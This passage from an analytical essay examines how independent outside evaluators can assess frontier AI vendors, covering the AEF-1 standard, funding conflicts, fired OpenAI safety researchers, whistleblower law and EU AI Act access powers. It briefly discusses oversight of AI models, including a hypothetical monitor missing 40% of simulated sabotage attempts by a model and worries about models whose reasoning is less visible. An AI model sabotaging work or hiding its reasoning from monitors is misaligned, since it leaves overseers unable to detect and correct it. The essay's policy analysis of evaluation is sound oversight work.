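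OpenAI's other defence is that these are first attempts. Its spokesperson Gaby Raila said that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that the company expects to deepen the relationships over time. The title of Apollo Research's announcement describes a pilot "towards" embedded evaluations, which suggests that Apollo doesn't consider the arrangement finished either. The defence is fair about timing, because OpenAI signed within about two months of Altman's pledge, and letting outsiders into live training runs requires security arrangements that probably didn't exist before. A vendor could also learn from six weeks with a few people before admitting more.

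The lack of agreed standards is a weaker excuse. The open letter had listed minimum conditions two months earlier and cited AEF-1, an existing standard for evaluators' operating conditions that METR and Transluce had already used. Some conditions would also have been easy to meet. Setting a date on which Transluce may publish its results on internal models requires no new security system, and neither does promising not to retaliate against employees who speak to evaluators.

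TheZvi welcomes the agreements because OpenAI chose credible partners for valuable work when nobody was forcing it to. He also observes that OpenAI linked them to its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that leaves the details of such arrangements open, and didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge. He reads this as a possible retreat from that pledge and hopes the pilots will lead to what Altman promised. ITPro thinks political pressure forced OpenAI to act. If that is right, OpenAI may offer less when the pressure eases.

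OpenAI described the November agreements as a first phase, with reports still to come. Transluce's six weeks should end in mid-January 2027, and its report will document its working conditions against AEF-1, so readers will see which requests OpenAI refused. The follow-up assessment planned for early 2027 will be a fair test of the claim that these were only pilots. If Transluce still can't publish results on internal models and still needs permission for each additional system, it will be hard to blame the limits on inexperience.

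## Which evaluators count as independent

AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, is a standard for judging whether an outside evaluation of an AI system was independent. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that Transluce founded and chairs, published it on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. Evaluators apply the standard to one evaluation at a time, so the same organisation can meet it at one company and fail it at another. Transluce plans to compare its working conditions at OpenAI with AEF-1 when it reports on its pilot there.

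### What AEF-1 requires

By the standard summarised in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), an evaluator needs at least open-ended access to the model's answers and ideally access to its internals. It also needs enough computing power to explore and repeat its tests, enough time to be thorough, and control over the evaluation's scope, methods and presentation of results.

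AEF-1 forbids the company under evaluation to exercise "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator. It handles most other ties to the industry through disclosure. The evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest, including any stake that a competitor of the company holds in the evaluator. A checklist also has specific questions, such as whether anyone on the evaluation currently works for the company or a direct competitor.

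SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, helped develop AEF-1 and has adopted it. Its practice illustrates what the standard involves on transparency. SecureBio publishes which tests it ran, with what settings and results, which versions of the model it could use and for how long. If it thinks its access was insufficient, it says so in its public report. The vendor sees the report in advance and can point out confidential business information for redaction, but may not remove unfavourable findings. SecureBio then tells readers whether any cuts materially affect its conclusions.

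AEF-1 doesn't forbid evaluators from taking a vendor's money. SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs and accepts nothing from others. It discloses which companies pay and never takes funding that depends on its results. Independence is harder to judge when payment starts to give a vendor control. A company that supplies 80% of an evaluator's income could control it without a seat on its board, but the clause on financial control gives no percentage.

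The AI Evaluator Forum lists Transluce, METR and SecureBio as early adopters of the AEF-1 standard, and people from all three helped write it. Readers can use AEF-1 to learn what to look for in a report, but it cannot make a vendor grant access. Evaluators complete the checklist themselves, so the standard also cannot stop them from rating themselves too generously.

### Five alleged loopholes

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), Bak-Coleman argued that the Forum's members are too closely tied to the industry to call themselves independent. The only reply he reports came from people involved in the Forum, who pointed him to the AEF-1 standard. Five days later, in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he criticised the standard for ignoring decades of work on conflicts of interest in fields such as medicine, and listed five loopholes in it.

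Bak-Coleman's complaint about **recent jobs and job offers** is valid. The checklist covers only people who "simultaneously" work for the company or a competitor, so an evaluator who left the company last month, or expects to join it next month, can truthfully answer no. Bak-Coleman says that when METR assessed Anthropic in November 2026, one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, and the checklist still recorded no simultaneous employment. He links to METR's own disclosures, so METR apparently told readers about the talks anyway. He also says that a former OpenAI employee worked on METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, and that the checklist didn't mention the earlier job.

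AEF-1's general duty to disclose potential conflicts arguably covers both cases, but a specific question is harder to overlook. Scientific journals routinely ask about recent interests, and *PNAS*, for example, treats those from the previous 48 months as relevant. The Forum could close this gap by adding one line to the checklist.

Bak-Coleman is right that the wording allows competitors to own evaluators. The ban on control applies only to the company under evaluation, so OpenAI could control a group that evaluates Anthropic as long as the group disclosed OpenAI's stake. A competitor may want a harsh report or a look at its rival's secrets. If two companies each controlled the other's evaluator, they might prefer to go easy on each other.

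Bak-Coleman's example is weaker than his general point. In April 2025 Anthropic invested in Goodfire, which is now one of OpenAI's embedded evaluators. But he acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Investors with small stakes often have none, so a ban on competitor control might not have affected this case. The Forum has since gone further than AEF-1, saying in its September letter that no frontier AI company, including a competitor of the one being evaluated, should own or govern an embedded evaluator.

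The criticism about personal ties is only partly right. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister before assessing it, and says no specific question on the checklist would reveal this. The questions appear to cover shares held by a spouse or dependant, but not those held by other relatives, friends or old colleagues. But the duty to disclose relevant conflicts is broad enough to cover a sister's shares, if the evaluator accepts that they are relevant.

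Some limit on what evaluators disclose is sensible, because the field is so small that a full list of friendships would be long and tell readers little. METR's policy has a useful test for what to include. Staff write down the full details of a potential conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have "materially less trust in the assessment". METR has to guess what the outsider would think, though, so it would help to publish the details whenever staff disagree about the answer.

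Bak-Coleman's November post is mainly about **donors with stakes in AI companies**. He describes billionaires who invest in AI companies and also fund charities, which in turn fund evaluators, while staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. A donor is neither the company under evaluation nor a competitor, so AEF-1's clauses on control and on competitors' stakes don't cover a donor's shares. Only the general duty to disclose could cover them. This looks like a real gap, and it matters because a donor can withdraw support without giving a reason.

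It is harder to tell whether donors' shares have influenced any findings. A donor with shares in Anthropic gains from a reassuring report, but many people who fund AI safety do so because they think AI is dangerous, and might welcome an alarming one. Bak-Coleman's evidence is a diagram of connections, which he made with extensive help from AI and asks readers to correct. It shows opportunities for influence but no altered report. He argues that individual motives are beside the point because the public has to trust the arrangement, and asks how people would feel about an oil-industry watchdog with similar backing. This is a good reason to publish donors' holdings, but a weaker reason to dismiss the evaluators' findings.

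Bak-Coleman is also right that AEF-1 cannot remove the hope of future access, but this is hardly a drafting mistake, since any evaluator that needs a vendor's permission has a reason to stay on good terms with that vendor. METR and Redwood admitted they had this incentive when they wrote their report on the Hugging Face attack, and NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between evaluators and the companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends agreeing on access rights before a review begins. This makes it harder for a vendor to restrict access halfway through, but the vendor can still decline to invite the evaluator back.

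AEF-1 could improve disclosure a little by requiring evaluators to report any further work they are negotiating with the vendor. Transluce has already disclosed that it hopes to do a larger assessment at OpenAI in 2027. A vendor could also commit to several evaluations at once, so that an evaluator wouldn't lose the next one by publishing an unfavorable report. A law that gave evaluators access without the vendor's permission would do the most to make them independent, as discussed in a later section.

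### Who pays the evaluator?

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that "the problem, as always, is money", and that evaluators need a viable business model. There are four main candidates for that model.

| Who pays | Example | Who can stop the money | Likely pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor | Anthropic pays Faculty, part of Accenture | The company under evaluation | To please the client |
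| Philanthropy | METR | A few large donors | To study what donors care about, and perhaps to spare their investments |
| A pooled industry fund | The boiler associations that became Germany's TÜV | The vendors acting together | To keep standards mild for everyone |
| A public body | The UK AI Security Institute | Ministers or legislators | To serve the government's aims for its AI industry |

Vendors have a reasonable case for paying auditors directly. They create the risk and earn the profit, so it seems odd for a charity to pay to check their work. Direct payment can also grow as fast as the demand for audits. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to confirm safety claims, supplement the companies' own expertise and add independence of method "in appropriate contexts". On this view, an audit is a specialist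 service like any other, and the vendor should buy it when it is useful.

A vendor that buys an evaluation also decides when it is useful and whom to hire. The pressure on the evaluator is greater when it has other business with the client. Anthropic is funding the work of Accenture's Faculty directly, and it already had a commercial partnership with Accenture. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the audit pays $2 million and the partnership brings in $50 million a year. If a harsh report adds even a 5% chance of losing one year of the partnership, the expected loss is $2.5 million, more than the audit fee. That could give a manager a reason to soften the report even if nobody at Anthropic makes a threat.

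AEF-1 would require Accenture to disclose the partnership but would not forbid the audit unless the partnership gave Anthropic control. The Forum's letter is stricter and rules out "other significant commercial business" between an embedded evaluator and the vendor, which the partnership seems to be. Anthropic could answer that a large consulting firm can supply more staff than a small non-profit and depends less on any one client. The second point has some force because a firm of Accenture's size could survive losing Anthropic's business, although the executives responsible for that account might worry more about losing it.

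Philanthropic funding lets an evaluator refuse the vendor's money. METR, which reportedly has $71 million in funding commitments, took no payment from OpenAI for its work on the Hugging Face attack. Few groups have that much funding. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy, in a call for proposals that ran until April 2025, expected to give between $200,000 and $5 million for AI evaluation work lasting six months to two years. A group that depends on such grants may be independent of vendors, but it has to satisfy a donor again fairly soon.

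An unpaid evaluator may still depend on the vendor for resources. Transluce's unpaid pilot relies on computing and devices from OpenAI, much as METR relied on free use of OpenAI's models. Adan and colleagues count an evaluator with a philanthropic grant as controlling its own resources for as long as the grant lasts, but one with a vendor's credits as only partly in control, because the vendor can withdraw them.

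With a pooled fund, no single vendor could cut off funding to an evaluator that embarrassed it. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* recommends Germany's TÜV organisations, which inspect cars, lifts and industrial equipment, as a model for AI. They grew out of associations that steam boiler owners formed in the nineteenth century to inspect their boilers. The owners had a strong reason to want honest inspections, because a faulty boiler could blow up their own factory. Much of the harm from a faulty AI model may fall on people other than the vendor, so vendors might prefer lenient inspectors.

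Nobody seems to have set up such a fund for embedded evaluations. In June 2025, the Frontier Model Forum announced grants for work on AI and biological risks, but funding research is different from paying someone to examine the Forum's members. A fund for audits would need a fixed formula for contributions and a board that the vendors didn't control. Otherwise, the Forum's members would be jointly hiring their own examiners.

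A publicly funded evaluator does not depend on the vendor's money, but the vendor may still have a role in the evaluation. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs independent evaluations with blind test data. The blind data makes it harder for vendors to prepare their models for the questions. Scale AI's *First Independent Model Evaluator for the USAISI* describes another arrangement, in which the company and the US AI Safety Institute developed tests together. Vendors could take these tests voluntarily and share the results with government institutes "if desired", so a vendor could presumably withhold results it disliked.

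A public body that relies on a private evaluator, such as Scale AI, can inherit that evaluator's conflicts of interest. Meta, which builds its own AI models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025. A government could avoid this problem by employing its own evaluators, though it would have to compete with AI companies for staff.

A pooled fund with an independent board seems the best of the four for routine audits, since vendors pay for the audits but none of them can choose its evaluator. Until such a fund exists, donations probably distort findings less than vendor fees do, provided evaluators name their large donors and disclose what those donors own.

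### How financial auditing handles the conflict

Public companies have paid their own auditors for generations. The best-known failure of this arrangement is Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001. In 2000, Andersen earned about $25 million from Enron for the audit and $27 million for other services, so a dispute over the accounts could have cost it more than the audit fee.

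Financial regulators let clients keep paying their auditors but restricted what else the auditors could do for them. Rule 2-01 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) closely fits the Accenture case. Under this rule, an accounting firm is not independent if it has a direct business relationship with a client during the audit, other than providing professional services or buying the client's products as an ordinary customer. Separate rules limit which services it may provide. Rule 2-01 also covers the firm's subsidiaries, so moving the audit to a specialist unit doesn't make the firm independent, and neither does disclosing the relationship.

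The SEC has enforced this rule. In 2004 one of its judges barred Ernst & Young from taking new public-company audit clients for six months because the firm had done joint business with the software company PeopleSoft while auditing it. If AI evaluators were under the same rule, Accenture would probably have to choose between having a joint business with Anthropic and evaluating it.

Finance also keeps managers from hiring the auditors who check their work. In US public companies, a committee of independent directors appoints the auditor. The international assurance standard ISAE 3000 allows an even wider separation. BABL AI's *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* explains that, under this standard, a regulator or a third party can commission an audit, as can the company itself. OpenAI could let the board committee that will receive Transluce's full report choose the evaluators as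 well. This would cost little and give managers less power over which evaluators the company rehires.

These rules reduce the conflict but don't remove it, because the auditor still wants to keep the client. Financial auditors also check accounts against detailed, widely accepted accounting rules, and AI evaluators have no equivalent. If an auditor passes false accounts, someone can later point to the rule the company broke. An AI evaluator who accepts a weak test can more easily say that experts disagreed.

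### Independent of whom, and able to do what?

An evaluator with no connection to the industry may not be able to judge the evidence. A retired judge with no shares, no friends at OpenAI and no wish to work there would pass every test in the previous pages, but she would have trouble telling whether a gap in a training log came from a routine crash or from somebody switching off a monitor. If she found nothing, her report might reassure the public more than it should. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people. Using honest but unqualified evaluators is one way this could happen.

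The people who can read such logs easily have often worked for a vendor. If the Forum barred anyone who had worked for a vendor in the past 48 months, the period *PNAS* uses, then in December 2026 it would exclude nearly everyone who had worked at a leading vendor since the release of ChatGPT. *PNAS* only requires disclosure, so it excludes no experts. Bak-Coleman cites a compromise from the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology, under which panel members with a relevant tie to a company may join the discussion but may not vote on recommendations that tie affects. Evaluators could adopt a similar rule. A former OpenAI engineer could tell the team which logs to request and what the entries mean, while colleagues without that history decided what the report concludes about OpenAI.

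Regulators and public institutes have begun to work on evaluators' competence separately from their independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents a workshop on the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science set out shared testing practices in its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document*. By then the network, whose ten members include Kenya, Japan and the European Union, had shifted its work towards strengthening the science of evaluation.

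Skill is of limited use to an evaluator who lacks the means to run a test. Adan and colleagues studied twelve African evaluation projects and the network's joint tests. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record of them running the models. Their work showed competence, but not that they could have repeated the evaluation if they doubted the results. In the African projects, evaluators who designed the tests but didn't control the computing, funding or model access behind them had at most partial independence. The same could be true of a skilled evaluator in San Francisco who works on the vendor's laptop.

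Even competent evaluators with good access disagree about how much their tests can establish. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is "very difficult" to learn much from a result outside the settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that evaluations are getting less accurate as systems become more complex. An AEF-1 checklist can help a reader decide whether the evaluator had reason to slant its conclusions. Checking whether the conclusions are right still requires the methods and enough of the evidence for another specialist to review them.

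## Employees who share findings with outsiders

Even a skilled, independent evaluator may not know what to ask for, but the vendor's employees often do, because they ran the tests, named the files and attended the meetings where managers discussed the results.

In the months before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI employees reportedly gave warnings that an outsider could have missed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, describes a letter to OpenAI from twenty Democratic members of the US House of Representatives. Citing *The New York Times*, they wrote that two employees had warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast for the models to ship on time. OpenAI's reply of 31 August to an earlier congressional letter didn't mention these warnings.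 An investigator who had spoken to either employee would have known to ask about the warnings.

Employees will share findings with outsiders only if they think it is safe. Suppose five people know about a missing test result, and each has a 30% chance of mentioning it to an evaluator. The evaluator then has an 83% chance of hearing about it (1 − 0.7^5). If a colleague's dismissal cuts each person's chance of speaking to 5%, the evaluator's chance of hearing about it falls to 23%.

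### The dismissals of October 2026

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. Tomek Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Mikita Balesni had also worked on investigating the attack. Jasmine Wang had signed a petition by AI company staff for slower development of the most advanced models. The three had also raised concerns inside OpenAI about new model designs that would be harder to understand or control, partly because some would write down less of their reasoning.

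Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, gives the fullest account of what happened. On 1 September the news site The Information reported that a new technique made OpenAI's Astra model more powerful but left less of its thinking visible. OpenAI opened a leak inquiry within weeks, and its security team asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt was then Redwood's chief scientist and had worked on the Hugging Face investigation as a contractor for METR. The security team saw that some of the researchers had set messages to delete automatically in their chats with him on the messaging app Signal. A week later OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

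OpenAI said it fired the three researchers for "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information" (CNBC, 2026). After they published a letter on 8 October, the company said it had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described, and denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns (ETV Bharat, *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'*, 2026). OpenAI also said that all three broke its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). It did not say publicly what information they had mishandled.

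The researchers say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information. Korbak says that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR, but that it gave no details and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reprinted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations.

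Both men suspect a further motive. Korbak believes OpenAI dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its models' reasoning. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Denies Firing Researchers Over AI Safety Warnings*, Balesni believes the three had put safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

OpenAI gave Wang a different reason, saying she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI said it had no problem with the access itself.

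OpenAI dismissed three people after a leak inquiry, and at least two of them had dealt with outside evaluators. It is alleged, but not established, that this contact caused the dismissals and that the three mishandled information. Both allegations could be partly true, since messaging an evaluator's contractor on an unapproved app is contact with an evaluator and also breaks a company rule. OpenAI said Signal was not approved but that using it was not the sole reason for the dismissals. Korbak reasonably calls disappearing messages a basic security practice, but they also prevent either side from showing what the deleted messages contained.

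OpenAI's silence leaves other employees guessing which conversations could get them fired, though the company may have good legal reasons not to discuss individuals. According to CNBC, Balesni said former colleagues feared the company would search their phones for messages to outsiders. The letter asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* treats this request as an early test of the company's intentions.

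The three had also worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR, but OpenAI signed with METR and other evaluators in November. In a letter on 29 October, the House Democrats asked Sam Altman to promise not to dismiss employees who share safety information. They also asked what the three had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising concerns or talking to safety groups. They wanted answers by 13 November, but a letter from individual members of Congress cannot compel a company to reply.

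### Why vendors restrict their staff

A vendor has stronger reasons to restrict employees than to restrict most outsiders, because employees can see so much. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see technical details of many projects. In October, US agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. A company with such security problems will be suspicious of private channels.

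Besides the trade secrets an AI vendor has to protect, its employees may know of unrepaired flaws and handle conversations that customers never agreed to let an evaluator read. These are strong reasons to stop employees from giving raw material to a reporter, but weaker reasons to stop them from disclosing a record's existence to an evaluator who has signed a confidentiality agreement.

Anthropic has tried setting limits by subject. In October it announced that METR staff would get "employee-like access" and said its own employees should share information with them, except in categories it thought especially likely to leak, such as model architectures. Anthropic employees therefore have a clearer idea of what they may say. But a model's architecture can determine whether people can read its reasoning, so the rule excludes the subject that most worried Balesni and Korbak.

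Balesni says that OpenAI gave him permission to speak to Greenblatt, and that he dealt with this by removing company secrets from a proposal about such designs before showing it to him. That works for a general argument, but a warning about a specific model may make no sense without the secret.

### What the law protects

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, added protections for some AI employees to the state's general whistleblower rules. Since 2 August 2026, the EU has protected people who report breaches of its AI Act. The United States has no federal whistleblower law specifically for AI, and CEB's *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit* (2026) described federal proposals on AI as stalled in January. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced one such bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025. It lapses in January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

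| Rule | Who is covered | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate |
| California's general rule | All employees, but not contractors | Any breach of the law, including SB 53 | A government or law enforcement agency, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate |
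| EU Whistleblower Directive | Employees, contractors and suppliers | Breaches of the AI Act | The vendor's internal channel or an authority such as the EU's AI Office; the public only in limited cases, such as imminent danger |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not in force) | Employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law involving AI, neglected dangers to the public, and security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology | Federal agencies, Congress, or a superior or colleague with authority to investigate |

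SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly. According to Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* (2026), it is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a model helping to create a biological weapon. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that a cyberattack of any size doesn't count if a person ordered the model to carry it out. It is also unclear which employees the law covers. It might protect everyone who works on information security, or only part of the safety team, and the courts may have to decide.

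The law is more favorable to an employee who gets to court. Under the text published by FindLaw (2026), she has to show that her protected report probably contributed to her dismissal. The vendor must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. She can also ask the court for a temporary order before the case is decided. The state's fine is at most $10,000, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size, so damages from a lawsuit are the more serious deterrent.

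The EU covers more kinds of worker, but AIWI, which publishes guidance for AI whistleblowers, says the protection against retaliation applies only to people with contracts under EU law. An engineer in San Francisco can report to the AI Office but would have to rely on its confidentiality for protection. AIWI adds that US staff may qualify for Securities and Exchange Commission protection under a separate procedure. Some EU countries may be late in applying the whistleblower directive to the AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

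Congress could also weaken California's protection while leaving the whistleblower section in place. Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* describes a leaked draft bill, circulated by Anthropic, that would bar states from requiring safety plans, independent evaluations or incident reports. If SB 53 lost those requirements, employees would have few violations of the law left to report.

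### A test result the vendor kept back

Suppose a safety engineer in California learns that her company's monitoring system missed 40% of simulated sabotage attempts by a new model. An evaluator under contract is assessing the system, but the company has given the evaluator only the results of an earlier test, in which the system missed 5%. The engineer tells the evaluator about the later test.

SB 53 almost certainly doesn't protect an employee who shares a finding with a private evaluator, because private evaluators aren't on its list of recipients. This holds however serious the finding is, and even if the evaluator has promised to keep it confidential. California's general whistleblower rule and the federal bill have the same gap. If her job includes talking to the evaluator, she may have broken no company rule, but a California employer can usually dismiss someone without giving a reason.

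She would be most clearly protected if the vendor had publicly claimed that the monitor missed only 5% and she reported the later result to the attorney general. SB 53 forbids large vendors from making materially misleading statements about catastrophic risks, and she would need only reasonable cause to believe that the vendor's claim was one. Her protection would be less certain if the vendor had said nothing in public. Withholding a result from an evaluator may break a contract without breaking the law, so she would have to argue that a weak monitor creates a catastrophic risk.

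Her position also changes if the evaluator is a government body. Telling the US government's AI institute, CAISI, would probably count as telling "a federal authority", although SB 53 doesn't define the term.

An employee might report a finding to her manager before telling an outside evaluator. The vendor, if it then dismissed her, would say it did so because she talked to the evaluator. If the finding was serious enough to qualify for legal protection, and she could show that her report to her manager contributed to the dismissal, the vendor would have to prove that it would have dismissed her for talking to the evaluator even if she had not made that report. Reporting internally first gives her some legal protection, but it also warns the vendor that she knows about the finding.

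EU law would protect an employee working in Paris under a French contract if she reported to the AI Office or through the vendor's internal channel and reasonably believed the vendor had broken the AI Act. It would also protect a contractor. Telling an outside evaluator would still be risky unless the vendor had appointed it to receive such reports.

The Institute for Law & AI says SB 53 doesn't protect evaluation providers from retaliation, so a vendor could end the evaluator's contract for taking the result to the attorney general. That contract may also restrict what the evaluator can publish of her account, as Apollo's contract does.

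### Board, regulator, evaluator or press

The engineer could also take the result to the board or a reporter. The table compares the four channels, assuming the law covers what she reports.

| Channel | Speed | Secrecy | Risk to the employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor's board | Immediate if she can reach a director; SB 53's internal process sends reports to directors at least quarterly | Stays inside the company, which may work out who sent it | Protected, but she continues to work for the people she reported |
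| A regulator | The EU's AI Office gives feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases | Anonymous at the AI Office; California doesn't require confidentiality for reports to its attorney general | Probably the lowest, because the protection is clearest |
| A contracted evaluator | Can be the same day, while the evaluation is still running | Confidential, but the evaluator's request for the record may reveal its source | No clear protection |
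| The press | Days or weeks | None for the finding; her own anonymity depends on the reporter and on the vendor's leak inquiry | The highest: SB 53 doesn't explicitly protect it, and the EU does so only in limited cases |

A board can act quickly on employees' concerns, but only if it listens to them. Some OpenAI staff who took security complaints to directors and senior managers before late 2022 concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* cites a report that OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 for allegedly leaking information. He says the real reason was that he had taken security concerns to the board. The article also cites a report that the investigation before Altman's return to the board that year gave employees no confidential way to share what they knew.

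SB 53 requires large vendors to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and to send monthly updates to the person who used it. But anonymity offers little protection when only a few people know about a test, and the law doesn't forbid the vendor from trying to identify that person.

A regulator offers employees more protection but may not be able to do much. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* lets people send documents and answer follow-up questions anonymously. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* says the AI Office should tell them within 14 working days whether it can handle the case. Transluce has six weeks at OpenAI, and an evaluator with that much time could finish its work before the AI Office reported any action. California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law.

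Wiblin argues for going public because companies fear that their staff will decide they are "the bad guys" and leave, so outrage can work faster than legislation. Going public makes sense when managers refuse to address a danger, but it is a drastic response to a missing test result, because publication could reveal how to get past the monitor before anyone has repaired it.

The evaluator is the best recipient for this result because it already understands the monitoring system, is bound to secrecy and can still change its conclusions. Legislators could protect employees who disclose to contracted evaluators, perhaps only those evaluators that have agreed to keep trade secrets confidential. A vendor could promise the same protection in its contract with the evaluator, without waiting for legislation. Until one of them does, a careful engineer has reason to take the result to an attorney general's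 office, which may not have anyone who can interpret it.

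## Laws that compel access, and a voluntary accord

Evaluators who work under contract see what the vendor agrees to show them, and employees who tell them anything further risk losing their jobs. A public authority with legal powers depends less on the vendor's goodwill, because it can order the vendor to hand over a test result and fine it for refusing. The European Union has gone furthest in granting such powers, which took effect in August 2026. The United States has relied more on incident reports, promises and lawsuits.

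### What the European Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has special rules for *general-purpose AI models*, which can do many tasks and which other companies build into their products. The strictest of these apply to models with *systemic risk*, roughly the most capable ones, whose failures could do harm across the EU. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rules through its AI Office.

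A case can go through five stages:

1. **Dialogue.** The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical talks with vendors as the "first tool of choice". The AI Office may use its formal powers when talks are not enough.
2. **Request for information.** Under *Article 91*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, the Commission can demand the documents that the Act obliges a vendor to keep, and anything else it needs to judge whether the vendor is complying. The request must state its purpose and set a deadline.
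3. **Evaluation.** *Article 92*, in the European Commission's edition, lets the AI Office test the model, after consulting a board of member states' representatives. The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the work.
4. **Preliminary findings.** The vendor has at least 21 days to answer these in writing.
5. **Decision.** The Commission fines the vendor or closes the case. It can also order the vendor to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

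The AI Office can evaluate a model on two grounds: to judge whether the vendor complies with the Act, if the vendor's answers were insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel of independent experts that advises the Office. The second ground doesn't require an earlier request to the vendor or any suspicion that it has broken a rule.

Under the European Commission's edition of *Article 101*, a vendor that intentionally or negligently refuses information or access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit is higher for turnovers above €500 million, so a vendor with a turnover of €20 billion can be fined up to €600 million.

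The same fine applies to incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. This could matter more than the fine for refusing to answer, since a vendor that wants to hide something is more likely to leave it out than to refuse. The first transcripts that OpenAI gave METR and Redwood covered only a minority of the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI faced no penalty for that. A vendor that gave the Commission such a partial answer and called it complete would risk a fine.

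A vendor may choose to pay a single fine rather than open its records. Uuk (2026) pointed out in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* that the Act mentions periodic penalties, which accumulate while a vendor refuses, but sets no grounds or amounts for them. The Commission's final rules didn't set them either. The threat of losing the European market is probably the stronger deterrent. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before formally opening proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the vendor has broken the Act.

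### What counts as access

The Act itself is vague about what an evaluator may see. It mentions access through *APIs*, the interfaces that programs use to send a model prompts and receive its answers, and through other suitable technical means, "including source code". A vendor could have disputed whether that includes the model's weights.

The Commission therefore wrote more detailed rules. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) reports that it published a draft dated 12 March 2026 and took comments until 9 April. It adopted the final version, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), on 20 July. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the rules have been in force since 10 August. They say that access may include:

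- the model's weights and source code;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state during an interaction;
- every level of access that the vendor gives its own employees.

This access goes at least as deep as the highest level that Charnock and colleagues proposed. Sam Altman promised embedded evaluators the same access in September, but OpenAI's November agreements didn't provide it. The Commission can't always demand all of it, because the access has to suit the purpose of the evaluation. Someone checking whether a chatbot refuses a certain kind of request wouldn't normally need its weights, and a vendor could challenge a demand for them in court.

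Under the rules, the Commission may also specify how fast the model must respond and how many requests it must handle, and the vendor may not impose technical limits that seriously hinder the work. METR and Redwood faced slow responses and caps on requests at OpenAI until the company relaxed its limits.

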